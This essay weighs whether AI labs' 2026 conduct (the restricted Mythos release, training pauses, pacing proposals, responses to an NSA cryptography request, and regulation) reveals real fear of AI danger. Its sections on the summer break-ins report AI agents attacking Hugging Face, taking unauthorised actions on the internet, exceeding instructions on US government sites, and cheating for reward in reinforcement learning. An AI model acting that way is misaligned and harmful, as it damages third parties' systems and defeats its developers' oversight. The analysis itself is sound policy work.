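On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that Mythos might enable cyberattacks unless software makers could first test it against their own defences. It therefore gave access only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* puts the membership at 12 founding organisations and about 40 vetted operators of critical infrastructure.

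The worry had a basis. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but it thought the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

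Anthropic gave up sales only temporarily. The AI vendor WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic's plan to let users eventually "deploy Mythos-class models at scale". On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic chose its customers for Mythos largely by what software and infrastructure they were responsible for, which fear of hackers explains and a shortage of chips does not. A company that believed only in AI's power might still have restricted the model because it was expensive to run. Members of the programme paid $25 for every million tokens (short chunks of text) that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote, so a search through a large program that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would have cost $3,750. If Anthropic was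 short of chips, it could not have served everyone at once, but it could have raised its price until demand fit supply and then sold to anyone who would pay.

Publicity is a better rival explanation. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of a language model, GPT-2, over concerns about misuse. The decision attracted a great deal of attention, and OpenAI released the full model nine months later. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Jack Clark, the policy director who explained that decision, was still arguing for caution in 2026. By then he was a co-founder of Anthropic, so the company's leadership knew how much attention a withheld model gets. Project Glasswing's members also included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which any laboratory would want as customers.

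However, this publicity had a drawback for Anthropic. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a laboratory which declares a model too consequential for an ordinary launch has conceded the main premise behind state control. A company that wanted only power and profit would be reluctant to give officials that argument. In June, the American government did restrict foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable for 18 days. Anthropic may not have foreseen this, though, and if it didn't, the restriction is not evidence about its motives.

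The details of both releases point to fear of misuse rather than of losing control. In April Anthropic limited who could use Mythos, and in June it limited what the public could ask for. Passing a hacker's request to a weaker model offers little protection against a model that misbehaves while carrying out an innocent request. The Cairo Review also mentions reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Someone worried mainly about hostile users could accept that because the NSA was a trusted customer, but someone worried mainly about the model itself would be uneasy about any customer using it to break into foreign systems.

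It is also unclear whether Anthropic feared a civilisation-scale catastrophe. A wave of hacking that closed hospitals and banks for a month would be terrible but fall far short of that. A power-only company would also want to avoid supplying the tool for such an attack, since victims would sue and legislators would respond. If 60% of laboratories that believed in danger would have restricted a model like Mythos, compared with 30% of power-only laboratories, the likelihood ratio is 2. An observer who initially saw a 40% chance that Anthropic's leaders believed in danger would then raise it to 57%.

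### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

By the summer of 2026, the laboratories had another reason to hold back, because their agents were breaking into other people's systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during security tests. Both companies stopped some of their training. In the autumn, their leaders proposed limits for everyone.

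| Act | Does it depend on others? | What the laboratory gave up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause, summer | No | Two weeks of some training |
| Anthropic's pause, summer | No | Several weeks of its riskier training |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | No | Training of its latest models until it had more safeguards |
| Amodei's proposed limits on the industry, September and November | Yes | Nothing until others join |
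| Altman and Brockman's proposed limits, 30 November | Yes | Nothing until others join |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model, 30 November | No | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period, 30 November | No | 14 days' use of each new frontier model for improving later ones |

Anthropic's summer pause covered high-risk forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. By September most of the training had resumed.

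These measures address how AI systems behave, and they responded to a small loss of control, since nobody had told the agents to attack those targets. However, a company that believed in AI's power and not its danger would probably have paused too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations of a trillion dollars. Few investors want shares in a company whose software carries out illegal attacks. Fixing the problem also helps the business. Both companies traced it partly to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to earn its reward by cheating, and a model that cheats in training will probably cheat on customers' tasks too.

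OpenAI's second pause is a little harder to explain this way. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it came hours after the company disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Nobody seems to have lost anything, so OpenAI had little reason to fear lawsuits. Yet it stopped training its latest models, said it would resume only when it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again in future. However, the websites belong to a government that can regulate OpenAI, which gave the company an ordinary reason to look careful.

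Altman and Brockman later wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Outsiders can't easily check that claim. A pause in training sets a company back little if its engineers have other work and its chips can serve customers in the meantime, but a lot if a competitor uses the weeks to overtake it.

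### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that training would start in January instead of November. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

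Two of the explanations for the summer pauses do not fit this delay. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted it, and Anthropic was no longer trying to attract buyers for its first public shares. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company had made its stock market debut on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Its new shareholders had little reason to welcome a slower schedule. Anthropic did not have a comfortable lead either, since Epoch AI had reported on 17 November that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied Anthropic's best.

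The delay has other ordinary explanations. A company that believed only in AI's power would also want to protect its weights from theft, and might accept a six-week delay for better security. Regulators in Washington and Brussels were asking how Anthropic contained its models, so a show of care was useful. The delay also left Anthropic with chips it could rent out or use for other research. Still, the delay has more of the marks of discriminating conduct than the restricted release of Mythos does. It bound only Anthropic, it was partly about the model's behaviour, and it put Anthropic's competitive position at risk.

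Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI so quickly that people can no longer understand or control the result. A company that believed only in AI's power would normally start using its best model this way on the first day.

Fourteen days is short, though. A laboratory that takes 100 days to build each model with the help of the previous one, and cannot start until that help is available, would need 114 days per model with a 14-day wait. Amodei acknowledged that he had called for a 60-day wait, which would raise the total to 160 days. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, which would raise it to about 370. These figures overstate the slowdown,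 because older models could keep helping during the wait.

Amodei would accept a wait of 60 days instead of 14 if every company had to observe it, and the difference could be a rough measure of how much he thinks competition constrains him. A frightened executive in a race would take this position, but so would one who wanted his rivals to wait, thought his own company could bear the longer wait more easily, and offered a short wait of his own to look sincere.

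### Offers that depend on others

Most of the laboratories' proposals would take effect only if others joined. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would pause if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches does not consider Clark cynical, but observes that his concern keeps hitting a "competitive wall". In September Amodei set out three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first.

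An offer of this sort costs its author nothing until someone accepts. Let π be the chance that the others accept, L what a pause would then cost the company, and b the goodwill it earns from making the offer. A power-only company will make the offer if:

b > π × L

Suppose a company would gain $50 million in goodwill by offering to pause if others do, and the pause would cost it $10 billion. If the company doesn't fear catastrophe and thinks the chance of acceptance is 0.1%, the expected cost is $10 million, so it will make the offer for the goodwill alone. If the chance is 5%, the expected cost is $500 million, and it won't make the offer. A company that fears catastrophe and values the reduction in danger at more than $10 billion will make the offer in both cases. A conditional offer is therefore almost no evidence of fear when everyone expects the others to refuse, but it becomes better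 evidence as an agreement becomes more likely.

A company can raise π by carrying out the parts of a proposal that need no one else's consent. Rivals will not agree to a pause they can't check, and Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. By admitting evaluators first, Anthropic made its larger offer slightly more likely to require a sacrifice.

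The calculation changes if L is negative, meaning the company would gain from a general slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei made his September proposal while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead loses little if all its competitors slow down too. Amodei's essay partly supports this reading, because he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai likewise sees Anthropic's initiative as part of a safety narrative that strengthens the company's market position.

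But the plan could change the order of the race. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require testing and let the government block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. The leading company would be the first to need stronger safeguards, and if its safeguards fell short, it would have to wait while its rivals caught up. A leader who believed in AI's power but not its danger would prefer a rule that slowed all companies by the same number of days, regardless of their safeguards.

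### OpenAI's proposal and the choice of measure

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

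They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Yet the proposal commits OpenAI to very little. As Constantin notes, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. A company that believed only in AI's power could sign it and expect to negotiate a limit it would not reach for years.

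They do suggest how to measure ability. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Better models score lower, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

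Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

That last objection matters for safety as well as fairness. Suppose two laboratories agree to stop at a perplexity of 5. One spends the next year on reinforcement learning, until its agents can run a company for a month without help. It has kept the agreement, yet its models are far more powerful. It has also shifted computing power to the kind of training that both laboratories partly blamed for the summer's break-ins.

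The dispute is poor evidence of what either company believes. A company that feared catastrophe would want a measure that tracked the danger, but each company would also prefer a measure that left it far from the limit. Publishing the scores helps because outsiders can see which company would reach a given limit first. If OpenAI asked for a first limit just beyond its own best model, that would be much better evidence of its beliefs than the proposal of 30 November.

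### New models after the September call

Critics compare these proposals with the products the companies released afterward. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, less than two months after Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed within about a week. Landymore, writing about Altman's worry that AI is moving too fast, sarcastically wishes that someone could do something about it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee interviewed by Nolan, welcomes the pauses as a first step but wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of decisions that each company makes for itself.

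The companies answer that stopping alone would achieve little, and Amodei says that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He also thinks that a careful company has more influence when it leads, because competitors copy its safety practices to attract the same recruits and customers. He admits that leading also speeds up the field. Altman and Brockman say that without shared rules, cautious laboratories will fall behind.

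The November releases give this answer some support. If Anthropic had withheld Fable 5.2, the public would still have had a model of about the same strength roughly a week later, so Anthropic would have made a large sacrifice for a tiny delay. If it had been a year ahead, releasing the model would have been much better evidence that its leaders were not worried.

The model of two racing states by Roussel and colleagues has the same feature. The temptation to race is greatest when the two are nearly level, because a small difference in speed can then decide who wins. A state with a clear lead may find it rational to pause even if its rival doesn't pause. The rival may then see a chance to catch up and keep racing, an outcome the paper calls "subversion".

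Competition can explain why Anthropic trained and sold Fable 5.2, but it is a poor excuse for skipping easy precautions, such as keeping an agent off the open internet during tests. According to Nolan, Anthropic now cuts off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, but it made that change only after models had caused trouble. This suggests the company had underestimated or neglected the risk, whatever its leaders believed about catastrophe in general.

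### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

Governments have shown less interest in a general slowdown. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and said people wanted to stop its progress because it was leading China by a lot. But an American agency has reportedly asked for restraint in one field.

In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Under the request, a small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their joint statement on 5 December did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to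 develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Someone who believed that AI was powerful but not dangerous would have made the NSA's request. The Cairo Review notes that the agency spies on foreign networks and protects American ones. A weakness in a code is useful for spying while few people know about it, and dangerous once an enemy does. Leaving the work to a small team would let the research continue and determine who controlled the results. The request is therefore almost no evidence about whether American officials fear losing control of AI.

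The companies gave up more than the agency would have, because a laboratory that breaks a famous code can expect headlines and new recruits, and restricting access to the findings postpones both. But the companies also have ordinary reasons for secrecy, since they rely on encryption to protect their own model weights, customers and bank accounts. The danger is misuse. A criminal who learned the method could use it without AI, so keeping it secret has little to do with whether AI systems obey.

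The lack of an announced pause also does not show that the companies were unconcerned. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Someone who agreed with her and greatly feared broken codes would want to work faster on replacing them.

### Regulation as evidence of belief

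Laws on AI can also reflect fear of catastrophe, but governments also regulate household appliances and banks. A rule that would serve no purpose if AI could cause only ordinary harm is better evidence of that fear.

The European Union's AI Act contains rules of both sorts. Since August 2026 it has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. This gives companies a good reason to avoid ordinary harm, but it is a poor defence against a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to collect the fine. A lawmaker who expected a catastrophe would rely on stopping a dangerous model in advance. The power to restrict sales does this only in part, since a model could escape from a data centre in California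 before it was offered to European customers. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models.

On the other hand, the code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control as a risk that developers of the most capable models must address. Ordinary product law doesn't need that idea, so its inclusion shows that some of the code's drafters took the possibility seriously, though it doesn't show how probable they thought it was. The rules also burden Europe less than they would burden the United States, because most frontier laboratories are American. But they still bind European developers, and European businesses may have to wait longer for new models.

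The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the break-ins as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that Reuters relayed. Even a regulator that had never thought about extinction would investigate a company whose product broke into other people's computers, so the Commission's demands would reveal more about its beliefs than the decision to investigate. Demanding better passwords and an apology to the victims would be consistent with believing only in AI's power, while demanding to know whether the next model can recognise a test and behave differently in one would suggest a greater fear.

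The American inquiries are weaker evidence still. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which would also let it investigate whether a carmaker's brakes work as well as advertised. The inquiry would make sense even if AI models could do nothing worse than leak someone's address.

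The White House has asked for access to models more than for limits on them. According to The Cairo Review, an executive order in mid-2026 rejected licensing for frontier models and created a voluntary arrangement in which laboratories let the government test new ones for 30 days before release. Officials who feared a catastrophe would want this early access, but so would officials who wanted to know what a new model could do for American or Chinese spies. The arrangement doesn't let the government stop a release, a power that only officials who feared a catastrophe would insist on.

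### Helping a rival to be safe

In the history of nuclear weapons, conduct separates the two beliefs more clearly. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies when states help their rivals keep nuclear weapons safe and secure. In the early 1960s the United States began to fit warheads with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authority. American officials told the Soviet Union about the idea, hoping it would install its own locks. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States also paid for safer transport and storage of Russian warheads.

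A state that believed only in the power of nuclear weapons would have had no reason to help its rival prevent unauthorised launches. It would have tried to stop the rival from having the weapons, or been content for them to be unreliable. The Americans shared knowledge and later gave money, but left the weapons in Moscow's hands. The locks would have been pointless if no warhead could go off without orders. If an official thought that an unauthorised Soviet launch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a million Americans, and that locks would halve that chance, they would expect the locks to save an average of 500 American lives a year.

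The locks were also meant to protect weapons from thieves and rebellious officers, and the later payments were also meant to buy goodwill in Moscow. But thieves and rebels matter only because the weapons are dangerous, so guarding against them still involves fear of what a rival's weapons might do against the rival's wishes. In this case, belief in danger did not depend on who won the arms race.

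Refusing to share safety technology would be weaker evidence of the opposite belief. Ding argues that the risk of sharing depends largely on the technology. An engineer can explain the principle of a coded lock without revealing how the warhead works. More complicated safety systems require engineers from both sides to work closely together, which risks giving away secrets. Even a frightened government may decide that the risk is too great.

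AI is probably closer to the complicated case. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army or a company, so a government that shared the method would strengthen its rival. Some safety knowledge should be easier to share without this effect, such as how to build a test environment that an agent cannot leave, or how to notice that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers, which is a small step in this direction. Telling a rival about an accident reveals much less than showing it how to prevent one.

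Suspicion makes such help harder to offer and to accept. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see every American safety standard as a possible way to exclude it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that might include China. This is another conditional offer, and it requires nothing of OpenAI until governments take it up.

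Laboratories already help their rivals a little by publishing safety research, which Chinese developers can read too. Amodei says that he wants competitors to adopt Anthropic's safety methods. But publishing also attracts recruits and brings prestige, so a company that believed only in AI's power might do some of it. There would be much stronger evidence of belief in AI's danger if a government barred the sale of advanced chips to a rival country but sent engineers to help that country's laboratories contain their AI agents. The ban would fit either belief, but sending the engineers would make little sense unless the government feared what an uncontrolled system could do to both countries.
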